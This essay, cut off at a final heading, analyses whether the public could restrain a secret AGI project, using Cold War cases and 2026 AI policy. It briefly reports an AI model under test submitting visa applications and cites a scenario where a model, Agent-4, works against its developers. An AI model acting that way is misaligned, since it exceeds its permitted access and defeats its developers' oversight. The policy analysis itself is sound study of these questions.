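The neutron bomb was a small nuclear warhead that killed mainly by radiation, with less blast than other nuclear weapons. NATO planners wanted it for stopping Soviet tanks without flattening the West German towns around them. They worked on it out of public view until 6 June 1977, when Walter Pincus of the *Washington Post* reported that he had found it in an energy agency's budget. The report caught President Carter's senior officials unprepared. According to van Dijk's *Prelude to the Euromissile Crisis* (2015), one aide recalled the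 defense secretary telephoning to ask, "What the hell are they talking about?"

American officials said they had discussed the warhead with their allies as many as four times before the leak, with no notable reaction. After the leak, the same governments were afraid to support the warhead openly. The weapon had not changed, so publicity is the best explanation for the change in their response, although Pincus reported that the West Germans had been lukewarm in 1976.

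Carter would not produce the warhead unless European governments agreed to take it. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, wanted Carter to decide first and did not want West Germany to be the only host. In the Netherlands, churches and a communist-led campaign opposed the weapon. The Dutch defense minister resigned over it in March 1978, and days later parliament passed a non-binding resolution against producing it. Even so, by mid-March the allies had almost agreed on a plan in which the United States would make the warheads but offer not to deploy them if the Soviet Union gave up its SS-20 missiles.

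Then Carter changed his mind and, on 7 April, ten months after the leak, deferred production. His national security adviser wrote that Carter did not want the world to think of him as an "ogre". Viola concludes in *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981* that Carter thought the political disadvantages outweighed the military advantages. The aide who remembered the telephone call blamed the Germans, who would deploy the weapon only if the Dutch did too. Van Dijk considers the public's aversion more decisive than the Dutch government's reluctance. These explanations overlap, since the political disadvantages came from public opinion. But a president with fewer doubts could probably have taken the deal.

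The deferral could be reversed. In *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President*, Carter (1978) also ordered new warheads for a missile and a large gun, designed so that the government could add the radiation feature later. President Reagan decided in 1981 to produce neutron weapons but keep them in storage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb*. The European protesters had kept the weapons out of Europe, but ADST, which collects American diplomats' recollections, notes that the fiasco made the Carter administration more determined to deploy longer-range missiles. Those missiles drew much larger crowds of protesters in the early 1980s.

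### A data-mining project and a Swedish bomb

Total Information Awareness began in 2002 at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It aimed to find terrorists by searching huge collections of data, possibly including Americans' travel, medical and credit card records. DARPA described the project openly. The project's director was John Poindexter, whose Iran-Contra convictions had been overturned by a court. Newspapers took notice in November 2002. In February 2003, after a reaction lag of about three months, Congress barred the government from using the system on Americans without congressional approval. Congress cut off the project's funding that September.

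But a classified annex to the same law let some of the work continue for foreign intelligence. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two major parts of the project had moved, under new names, to a research group at the NSA's headquarters. Throughout the dispute the NSA was also running its secret warrantless program, which Congress left alone and almost none of its members knew about.

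Sweden came closer to building a nuclear weapon than most countries that never built one. Its defense researchers began studying the bomb in 1945, and in 1954 the head of the armed forces publicly asked for one. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and their women's federation came out against the bomb in 1956. A 1957 poll found 40% of Swedes in favor and 36% against. In 1958 the government allowed only research into protection against nuclear weapons and put off deciding whether to build a bomb. Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

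The delay gave opponents time to win over the public, and by the late 1960s a clear majority was against the bomb. The armed forces had also realized that a bomb would take money from aircraft and other conventional weapons, and many officers expected the United States to help if the Soviet Union attacked. The label "protection" had understated the scope of the permitted research. In 1985 the magazine *Ny Teknik* reported that this research had gone well into bomb design, although a government inquiry later concluded that it had stayed within parliament's rules.

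Sweden looks like weaker evidence of public influence when compared with Switzerland, another neutral country that was considering a bomb. In April 1962 Swiss voters rejected a ban on nuclear weapons by almost two to one, yet Switzerland never built any. Public opposition may have mattered in Sweden, but a small, rich country could evidently forgo nuclear weapons even when its voters wanted to keep the option.

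### Programs that stayed hidden

In the 1970s Britain secretly upgraded the warheads on its submarine missiles to get past the defenses around Moscow. The program, Chevaline, began under a Conservative government and continued under Labour, which had told voters in October 1974 that it had renounced any new generation of strategic nuclear weapons. Chevaline arguably kept to the letter of that pledge because it reused the old missiles. A few ministers controlled the program, and most members of Parliament had no idea how much it cost.

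Francis Pym, defense secretary in the next Conservative government, revealed the program in January 1980. By then its cost had risen from an early estimate of £175 million to about £1 billion, partly because of inflation. A parliamentary committee complained in 1982 that nobody had told Parliament about the cost, but the new warheads entered service that year. Labour ministers had good reason to expect a row, since much of their own party wanted fewer nuclear weapons. In this case latent opinion probably encouraged them to keep the program secret, and perhaps to choose an upgrade over a new missile that would have been harder to hide.

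The F-117, an attack aircraft designed to avoid radar, first flew in June 1981. The US Air Force did not admit that it existed until November 1988, five years after it was ready for combat. Its secrecy was incomplete, because the Pentagon had announced in 1980 that it was working on technology for avoiding radar. In 1986 a toy company sold a model of the supposed plane, which looked nothing like the real one.

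Corona, the first American series of spy satellites, stayed secret longer. President Eisenhower approved it in 1958, and it took its first successful pictures of the Soviet Union in August 1960. Officials told the public that the early launches belonged to a scientific program called Discoverer. Corona flew until 1972, and the government declassified it in 1995.

These two cases show that a large program can stay hidden for years, but they offer little evidence about whether secrecy kept the public from stopping something it opposed. Most Americans would probably have approved of a plane that was hard to shoot down and a camera pointed at the Soviet Union. Chevaline is better evidence because it had obvious opponents, and secrecy kept them from debating it during the decade when the government spent most of the money.

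### When alarm produced more missiles

Corona also helped end a scare in which the public pushed for more weapons, as it had in the hydrogen bomb decision of 1950. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, many Americans feared that the Soviets were getting far ahead in long-range missiles. Intelligence agencies warned that the Soviets might have hundreds within a few years. Part of a secret report to Eisenhower leaked to the *Washington Post* that December, and Democrats, including John F. Kennedy, attacked the president over the "missile gap".

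Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap, partly because of photographs from secret spy planes, but he would not reveal the evidence. He approved more missiles than he might have otherwise, though fewer than his critics wanted. Kennedy won the 1960 election and soon sped up production of missiles and the submarines that carried them. In September 1961 a new intelligence estimate, based partly on Corona's pictures, put the number of Soviet long-range missile launchers at between 10 and 25. The United States was well ahead, and it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

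Senators, newspaper columnists and the air force, which stood to gain, promoted the idea of a missile gap; it did not originate with voters. Kennedy also had military reasons to want missiles that could survive a surprise attack. Still, the scare made restraint harder to defend, and Johnson remembered it when he approved Sentinel. A study limited to cases in which the public stopped something would leave out the missile gap.

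### How much restraint comes from the public?

Some researchers have tried to collect cases of restraint more systematically. Matthijs Maas's essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists technologies that governments or inventors delayed, abandoned or never built, including nuclear-powered aircraft, weapons that scatter radioactive dust and an early Soviet internet. Maas also counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that countries pursued or considered, most of which they abandoned. In an online comment, he described a wider list of about 160 candidates, many of which needed much more research.

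According to the essay, restraint seems to have come from real concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure only "in a few cases". More often it came from cost, doubts about whether the technology would work, political instability or fights between agencies. Since public pressure is only one of the causes in that small group of cases, it seems to account for a small share of restraint.

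We can't estimate that share reliably. Maas collected examples rather than drawing a sample, and it is unclear why many of the technologies were abandoned. For example, he attributes the early decline of electric cars partly to the more masculine image of petrol engines, but poor batteries may explain it just as well. He also thinks his list may be too short, because some projects ended without leaving public records. Even a perfect list of abandoned technologies would not show how often the public fails to stop a program, because it would leave out the programs that went ahead.

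The research group AI Impacts has studied fewer cases in more depth. It looks at technologies that somebody had a strong incentive to pursue but did not pursue because of harms to others. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three investigated cases: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. According to its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the public played a large role in two of them. Public outcry led to strict safety rules for nuclear power, and a backlash against early medical trials shaped the ethical standards that now make deliberate infection rare. Scientists and small activist groups mattered more in geoengineering, where they blocked even modest experiments.

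In these cases the public influenced technology mainly through regulators. Regulators are blamed for approving something dangerous but rarely for blocking something useful, so the rules can outlast the outcry that created them. Slower deployment can also slow a technology's development. Fewer new nuclear plants meant fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, which made the next plant harder to justify.

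None of the three was a secret military program, and the project lists weapons only as cases it has not investigated. A classified program may never face an independent regulator. AI Impacts warns that governments will do things most people consider unethical if they can do them in secret, citing Soviet research on biological weapons. It also questions how strong the temptation was in its own cases, because the benefits of safer energy or faster vaccines would have gone mostly to society, not to whoever made the decision. A government racing a rival, by contrast, expects to keep most of the benefit.

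### Visibility, local harm and cost

The table compares the eight additional cases on whether people could object, whom the program seemed to threaten, and what the government gave up.

| Program | Could people object in time? | Who felt threatened | What the government gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Yes | Residents near the planned bases | The city sites, and later most of the others |
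| Neutron bomb | Yes, after the leak | Europeans who lived on the likely battlefield | Production until 1981, and deployment in Europe |
| Total Information Awareness | Yes | Americans whose records it might search | The central project, but not all of its parts |
| Swedish bomb | Yes | Swedes who feared becoming a target | A weapon its armed forces wanted less and less |
| Chevaline | No | Nobody near at hand | Nothing |
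| F-117 | Hardly | Almost nobody at home | Nothing |
| Corona | No | Almost nobody at home | Nothing |
| Missile gap | Yes | Americans who feared Soviet missiles | Nothing, and it built more missiles |

Visibility seems close to necessary for mobilized opinion to have an effect. The best evidence is the neutron bomb, which allied officials quietly accepted until newspapers reported on it, and Total Information Awareness, a data-mining project that Congress defunded while a secret program with similar aims continued. But the missile gap shows that visibility does not determine whether the public will push for a program or against it.

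Local or personal harm helps explain why people objected. Suburban parents who knew little about nuclear strategy opposed Sentinel, just as others had worried about strontium-90 in milk. Such harm gets people's attention quickly, but governments can often remove it and keep the program, as Nixon tried to do by moving the missiles. Opponents did better when their local fight drew in legislators with wider objections.

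The programs that governments gave up also tended to be ones they could do without. Safeguard did not work very well, the neutron bomb was not essential to NATO's strategy, and Sweden's generals preferred aircraft. This matches the phone records program, whose value the NSA had doubted. However, it is easy to judge afterwards that an abandoned program was never worth much. Maas warns that people often explain restraint away by assuming a government would have raced ahead if the technology had been any good. Before Carter deferred the neutron bomb, American and European officials were calling it militarily valuable.

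None of this gives a base rate, the share of secret programs that the public changes. The success rate among the cases here would reflect only which cases historians studied and which ones fit this question. It would also depend on whether Sentinel counts as a success in 1969, when its bases moved, or only in 1972, when a treaty limited them. Estimating the base rate would require a complete list of classified programs, including those that officials abandoned before outsiders heard of them, and a record of their reasons for doing so.

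## How secret is advanced AI development in 2026, and what does the public think of it?

Private companies build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, and sell the public access to most of them. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download many of theirs. Frontier AI is therefore far more visible than the atomic bomb was in 1944, when most of the legislators who funded it did not know what the money was for. But outsiders mainly see finished products, and the companies and the government decide how much else to reveal.

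### What outsiders can and cannot see

The most popular AI products have more than a billion users, so many people know roughly what the released models can do. The data centers that train and run them are hard to hide because they need building permits, power lines and enormous buildings. Developers also publish safety reports on new models, including test results on dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. Anthropic has had to disclose more since it joined the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026, because listed companies must publish regular accounts and warn investors about serious risks to their business. The listing raised a record $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026).

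Companies keep their newest models to themselves while they train and test them. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but said it would not release a model that good at mathematics for many months. The announcement made the model a shallow secret. Outsiders can't tell how many other models are deep secrets, as Agent-4 was in *AI 2027*. Safety reports don't solve this problem, because a company usually publishes one when it releases a model, and its own staff may have been using the model for months by then.

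Military use is even harder to follow, and secret operations abroad can involve the same technology that offices use as an ordinary product. Adevărul, citing Al Jazeera, reports that the American armed forces used Anthropic's model, Claude, in classified systems and reportedly in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the armed forces also used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran.

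### Does the government have an AGI project?

The government's published plans for AI do not describe an AGI project. The broadest of them is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June. He told defense and intelligence agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models, and allowed them to develop AI internally where a commercial product would not be secure or suitable. He also ordered them to adopt the newest models faster, to close a "capability gap" between the public and national security staff. The public had access to the better models, the reverse of the gap in *AI 2027*.

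Other parts of the memorandum would suit a more secretive effort. Trump asked officials to plan high-security computing facilities and to help willing companies vet their staff and protect their data centers. He also ordered a classified annex within 90 days. Security tightens in a similar way in Aschenbrenner's scenario of a government project. But the US government would take much the same steps if it only wanted to stop China from stealing American models, so they are weak evidence that it plans to build AGI itself.

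The Genesis Mission is the nearest thing to a declared national AI project. According to TRT World, the Department of Energy is to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI agents in a single platform. The mission's stated purpose is faster scientific discovery, though the June memorandum also gave it a role in national security. Some legislators have mentioned AGI by name. A proposed amendment that the House Rules Committee published in June would have the Pentagon set up a team to monitor China's progress towards AGI.

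None of this rules out a deep secret. A secret project on the scale of the leading companies' work would need huge numbers of chips, a great deal of electricity, and researchers whose colleagues would notice their absence. A small classified team adapting a commercial model would be much easier to hide, and the memorandum allows agencies to have one. On the public evidence, the government buys frontier AI and helps to protect it but does not run or closely direct its development. AI is therefore partly securitized, but there is no known securitized AGI project.

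Officials have treated AI's ability to find and fix software vulnerabilities as an emergency. In May Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at this, was "a separate national security moment" for the whole government to handle. In June the White House issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which has the government work with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to find software vulnerabilities and patch the most urgent ones first. The order's timing and subject suggest that Mythos influenced it, but don't prove it.

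### The Pentagon blacklists a supplier

The government's most public confrontation with an AI company has been over how the military may use a model rather than how fast companies should build one. The Pentagon wanted access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and talks collapsed in the winter. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, and used it to keep Anthropic's products out of military contracts.

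Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled against one designation and found that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of the company, in violation of its right to free speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an adversary, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026). The Washington judges accepted that the way Anthropic trains Claude could limit military operations even if the company had no hostile intent and could not alter the model after delivery.

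They also concluded that the Pentagon was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public warnings about AI. The distinction matters because a developer that expects to lose government business for speaking out has a reason to keep quiet, and the public will then hear less. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed to win only once to create legal risks for contractors that use Claude. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), but Morse expects the court to grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

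On 20 November Michael said that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a broader description than the two limits Anthropic had insisted on in the talks. He also said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war. It had used the model against Iran but may have stopped by then, since its deadline for ending work with Anthropic was 30 September, according to Mondaq.

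People know about these contract terms because Anthropic fought the government in open court. Unlike most citizens, the company could easily show that the government had harmed it. If it had accepted the Pentagon's terms in private, voters might never have heard that anyone had objected to autonomous weapons. Under the June memorandum, agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or change it significantly without the government's approval. A company can still refuse to sell, but it would have much less power over a model it had already delivered.

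### A voluntary accord and a 120-day task force

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised to monitor what their models can do, form internal teams for this, work with outside auditors and set up an independent committee to supervise the teams (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026). The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

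Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and Michael. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organizations and public interest groups as well as AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

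The Force has been active since then, but it has mostly organized itself, commissioned studies and talked to companies.

| Date in 2026 | What officials did | New legal duty for AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | Trump signed the Accord with six companies | None |
| 4 October | Trump announced the Force | None |
| Mid-October | The Force's leaders warned companies to report incidents promptly | None |
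| 15 October | The Force adopted its charter and commissioned a report on AI risks | None |
| 5 November | The Justice Department announced its own AI task force | None |
| 3 December | Officials and the six companies agreed on deadlines for the Accord | None |

Gold (2026) first reported the charter's adoption in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The president's science advisers will write the risk report, which is to cover cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and control of the models. The Force's own report to Trump is due 120 days after the October meeting, around 12 February 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, that report will discuss civil liberties, standards for advanced models, and the harm that too much regulation could do.

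The December meeting made the Accord more specific. By the end of the year, each company is to have an internal safety team and an outside auditor, and to announce how it will stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes a White House statement that they also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then. The reported commitments do not require anyone to publish the auditors' findings.

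Officials and the companies also repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This assessment may well be right, but most people can't check it, and they would have to rely on the same officials to tell them if it changed.

Two House Democrats have criticized the Force. Lori Trahan objected that it lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would protect anyone or just serve as public relations. Neither the Accord nor the Force has yet produced a binding constraint on a developer, although Clayton says the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with AI wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

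### Most Americans think AI is moving too fast

From 24 to 28 September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults whether AI in the United States was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said too fast and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. The share who said too fast was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

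Someone can think AI is developing too fast without wanting the government to order a pause. People also gave different reasons for thinking so. In Ortutay and Sanders (2026), *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, a truck driver in Minnesota worries about driverless trucks taking his job, while a science teacher in Utah is frustrated that the president opposes regulation. New job protections might satisfy the driver even if AGI research continued at full speed.

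The poll also asked what the government's priorities in AI should be. About eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. The public thus seems less worried about China than President Trump is. He has resisted slowing down because he thinks China would gain an advantage, even as leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

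But respondents could call every item on the list important, and did not have to choose between human control and staying ahead of China. When Gallup asked Americans about a related choice in the spring of 2025, 80% wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Gallup did not tell them that China would continue at full speed. In the 1950s most Americans supported a mutual halt to nuclear tests but opposed stopping alone, and opinion on AI could divide the same way. iDNES.cz notes that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, have agreed that AI needs safety measures, so a poll question about a joint slowdown would no longer be purely hypothetical.

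In the poll, 67% disapproved of how Trump handles AI and 31% approved. These figures are similar to those in the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, where 60% disapprove of the leading company and 25% approve, but disapproval of Trump's handling of AI partly reflects what people think of Trump. The Democrats have gained little from this disapproval, since 23% trusted them more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither party. The poll ended a day before Trump signed the Accord, so it can't show whether the Accord or the Force reassured anyone.

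*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) concludes from the polls that voters are wary of AI but do not yet rank it high among the issues that decide their votes. Politicians can therefore ignore the 64% fairly safely as long as those people vote mainly on other issues.

### Protest, power bills and the midterms

Street protests about AI safety appear to be small. An Associated Press photograph, published with *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), shows a small group holding signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety that autumn. One photograph can't establish the size of a movement, but this group was far smaller than the 10,000-person protest in Washington that the *AI 2027* scenario describes for late 2026. Petitions have attracted more people. More than 100,000 signed an October 2025 statement from the Future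 of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

Data centers have caused much more local conflict. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows these disputes, counted $64 billion worth of American projects that met local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. Developers lost or abandoned $18 billion worth of them, and the rest were delayed. By autumn 2026, data centers had become a prominent issue in several major election campaigns. HR NEWS attributes this opposition more to electricity bills than to abstract fears about AI. In that respect, it resembles the campaign against missile bases in the suburbs.

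Developers can often respond as the army did, by changing the site or the design. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a data center called Project Blue, after residents objected to how much water it would use. The developer carried on outside the city limits with a cooling system that needed far less water. The residents won a real concession on water, but it would have done little to reassure someone worried about AGI.

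Still, opposition to data centers could affect AGI development even if the opponents never think about AGI. Large models need huge amounts of electricity, and a company that loses a site may spend months finding another. If enough towns refuse data centers, a campaign about utility bills could slow AI development more than a protest about superintelligence. But the larger companies can look for sites in other states or abroad, so the delay may be small.

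The AI industry seems to have noticed the public mood. Its political groups had planned to support friendly candidates and punish those who wanted stricter rules. HR NEWS, summarizing an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the two largest networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries and then largely stopped. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. The Intercept attributes the retreat to public dislike of data centers and of AI itself. If that is right, latent opinion changed how the groups spent their money. But they may also have favored primaries because those races cost less to influence, and they did help defeat one of their targets.

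Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, with at least 54 seats in the Senate and 252 in the House while votes were still being counted, according to Novak's *DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This*. Few people trusted the Democrats more on AI, so it would be a mistake to read the result as a vote against it. The main effect on AI policy may come from committee chairs, who from January will be able to call hearings and demand documents. Novak expects the new majority to start investigations, though more over the companies' dealings with Trump than over the technology.

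### What did disclosed incidents lead to?

Companies often learn about a dangerous incident well before the public does. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that was using Claude to attack about 30 organizations, and it later blamed a group backed by the Chinese state. It told the public about two months later, on 13 November. The delay was reasonable, since Anthropic used some of that time to investigate, ban accounts and warn the victims. But the public learns about such incidents only when a company thinks it is ready to disclose them.

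An incident involving a model that Anthropic was testing prompted the Force's first action in October 2026. The model had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). The Force's leaders then told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting that week, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

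The incident also fits the companies' December promises to announce controls that would keep models out of systems they were not supposed to enter. The companies had already accepted the general idea of internal controls in September, so the visa applications can't explain the Accord itself, though they may have helped make it more specific. Officials reacted quickly, issuing the warning within days and the deadlines within two months, but they were already working on AI. There is little sign that public anger about the visa applications forced them to act.

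Michael is now designing a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). The Force will also consider whether the law should require such reports. A requirement would be the first binding constraint to come out of its work. The reports would go to the government, however, not to the public. If officials classified them, some company secrets would become state secrets, and an employee who revealed one could go to prison instead of just losing a job.

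California already requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law took effect in January 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, so it was not a response to the incidents of 2026. The public can't request the individual reports, although the state is due to start publishing yearly summaries in 2027, without naming companies.

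The federal government may also challenge the law. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the Justice Department's new task force takes over the work of an earlier one. The administration created the earlier one to challenge state AI laws in court.

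## Would the public have the time and means to influence a secret AGI project?

Opponents of a government's securitized AGI project could influence it only if they learned of it while they could still change it and had some leverage over the people in charge. Past cases offer a rough guide to whether they would meet these conditions. The table lists the cases with the clearest dates or lessons.

| Case | Type of secret | Reaction lag | Main route | What changed | Substitution |
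|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Deep for most voters until August 1945 | 12 months, to the Atomic Energy Act | Scientists' testimony, with allies in government | Civilians took over from the army | None needed, since bomb production continued |
| Atmospheric tests | Shallow | 56 months to a voluntary halt, 113 to a treaty | Protest and foreign opinion | Most fallout ended | Underground tests |
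| MX missile | Shallow | No clear starting date | Lobbying and votes in Congress | 50 missiles instead of 200 | Other new weapons went ahead |
| Missiles in Europe | Shallow | 96 months from NATO's decision | Allied publics and governments | Both sides scrapped their missiles | The treaty left out missiles on ships and aircraft |
| NSA phone records | Deep, apart from a disputed report in 2006 | 7.5 months to presidential limits, 24 to a statute | Leak, lawsuit and Congress | Phone companies kept the records | Narrower requests that still produced hundreds of millions of records |
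| Section 702 | Shallow | No general warrant rule after 13 years | Congress and the courts | Internal rules on searches | Agencies can buy data from brokers |
| Sentinel | Shallow | 4 months | Local protest, then Congress | The sites, and later the number of bases | Bases near missile silos |
| Neutron bomb | Deep until June 1977 | 10 months | Leak and allied publics | Carter deferred production | Warheads that could take the radiation feature later |
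| Total Information Awareness | Open | 3 months to first limits, 10 to defunding | Press and Congress | The central project ended | The NSA took over some parts |
| Chevaline | Deep | No constraint | None | Nothing | None needed |

Two of these dates overstate the public's influence, because neither the 1958 testing halt nor Carter's deferral of the neutron bomb was strictly a binding constraint.

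The fastest reactions took three and four months and were to programs the government had never hidden. When a leak revealed the program, the first limits took seven months or more. These are very few cases, but they suggest that secrecy delays the public's influence even after a program is revealed, because legislators and judges first have to find out what the program does.

### What would carry over to AGI?

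The existence of an AGI project would probably be a shallow secret. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States could hardly hide a project to build superintelligence from China, which could monitor energy use, infrastructure, supply chains and what researchers were doing. They also expect a race to be secret and to proceed without public input. Both can be true if China knows that the project exists while American voters know little about what it can do, since Chinese intelligence would have no duty to inform them.

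Katzke and Futerman also think such a project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That is harder to believe because the same companies serve more than a billion users and do the most advanced research, and a data center looks much the same from the road whether it is serving users or doing research.

Reporters can uncover some of what a company does for the government. The Intercept sued to obtain records of military work by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) uses those records to show how closely the companies work with the armed forces. But lawsuits are slow, and officials could classify the most important records.

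Congress's control of funding helped to cut the MX, but it may not work on AGI. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain takes in $35 billion in 2026, with no sign that it depends on Congress for funding. A project on Aschenbrenner's model would be more exposed because it needs enormous sums from Congress. But a private company has customers, investors and neighbors who can put pressure on it directly, as Tucson residents did over a data center.

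Foreign voters had influence over the neutron bomb and the missiles in Europe because NATO wanted to put the weapons in their countries. An American AGI project could avoid that influence by keeping its computers at home. It might still depend on foreign suppliers, since more than 80% of American AI chips come from Taiwan in the scenario. But Taiwan depends on the United States for its defense, so it could hardly threaten to withhold the chips.

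The scenario also includes a small example of substitution. OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only releases to outsiders as deployment, so it can use a model internally for months without telling the institute. A law that regulates only released models would leave the same gap. Moving a huge data center abroad to escape a law would be much harder than delaying a release, so limits on chips or electricity might leave less room for substitution.

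### Five months, two years or ten years

A constraint can matter only if it arrives before the project reaches a point at which nobody can restrain it. If the project reaches that point at time T after disclosure, and the constraint arrives after a reaction lag L, then L must be shorter than T, and the constraint has T − L in which to work.

Superintelligence is a reasonable place to put that point. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people who controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, which would make a successful coup far more likely. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain announces AGI in July 2027 and superintelligence arrives in December, so T is about five months. The table shows how many months would have been left for each past constraint if T were five months, two years or ten years.

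| Past constraint | L in months | T = 5 months | T = 2 years | T = 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First limits on Total Information Awareness | 3 | 2 | 21 | 117 |
| Removal of Sentinel's city sites | 4 | 1 | 20 | 116 |
| Obama's limits on phone records | 7.5 | Too late | 16.5 | 112.5 |
| Carter's deferral of the neutron bomb | 10 | Too late | 14 | 110 |
| Atomic Energy Act | 12 | Too late | 12 | 108 |
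| USA FREEDOM Act | 24 | Too late | 0 | 96 |
| Halt in nuclear testing | 56 | Too late | Too late | 64 |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 113 | Too late | Too late | 7 |

If the public had five months, only the two quickest reactions would have come in time, and neither stopped its program. With two years, five of the eight would have come in time. The USA FREEDOM Act would have been borderline because its new system for phone records began almost six months after Obama signed it. With ten years, even the test ban treaty would have come with seven months to spare.

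The date of disclosure also matters a great deal. The public first hears of Agent-4, the model that seems to be working against its developers, in October 2027. That leaves two months, which is shorter than any lag in the table. If OpenBrain had instead told the public in March, when it built an AI that could out-program any human, T would have been nine months, which is longer than the lag before Obama limited the phone program.

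These figures depend heavily on how fast AI improves, and so does whether the public would have time to act. The AI Futures Project thinks the AI gains it depicts for 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower. Dividing and multiplying the five months by five gives a T of between one and 25 months. At one month, no past reaction would have been quick enough, while at 25, Congress would have had just enough time to pass the USA FREEDOM Act.

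Politicians can also act faster when they are frightened. President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But that law expanded surveillance, and an emergency law on AGI might likewise give the project more money and secrecy.

A weak measure can also lengthen T if it comes quickly. The voluntary halt in testing gave negotiators almost three years, although they did not finish in time. A six-month pause in AGI research would give Congress or diplomats six more months if the developers actually stopped.

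The table can show which reactions would be too slow for a given T, but not how likely a quick one is. Two of the eight lags are shorter than five months, but that 25% share is not a reliable estimate of the public's chances, because the list counts the phone program and nuclear testing twice each and leaves out programs that were never constrained, which have no lag to measure. Adding ten such programs would reduce the share to 2 in 18, or 11%, and nobody knows how many there actually were. Most of the cases also come from one country during one rivalry.

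### Could the staff stop it?

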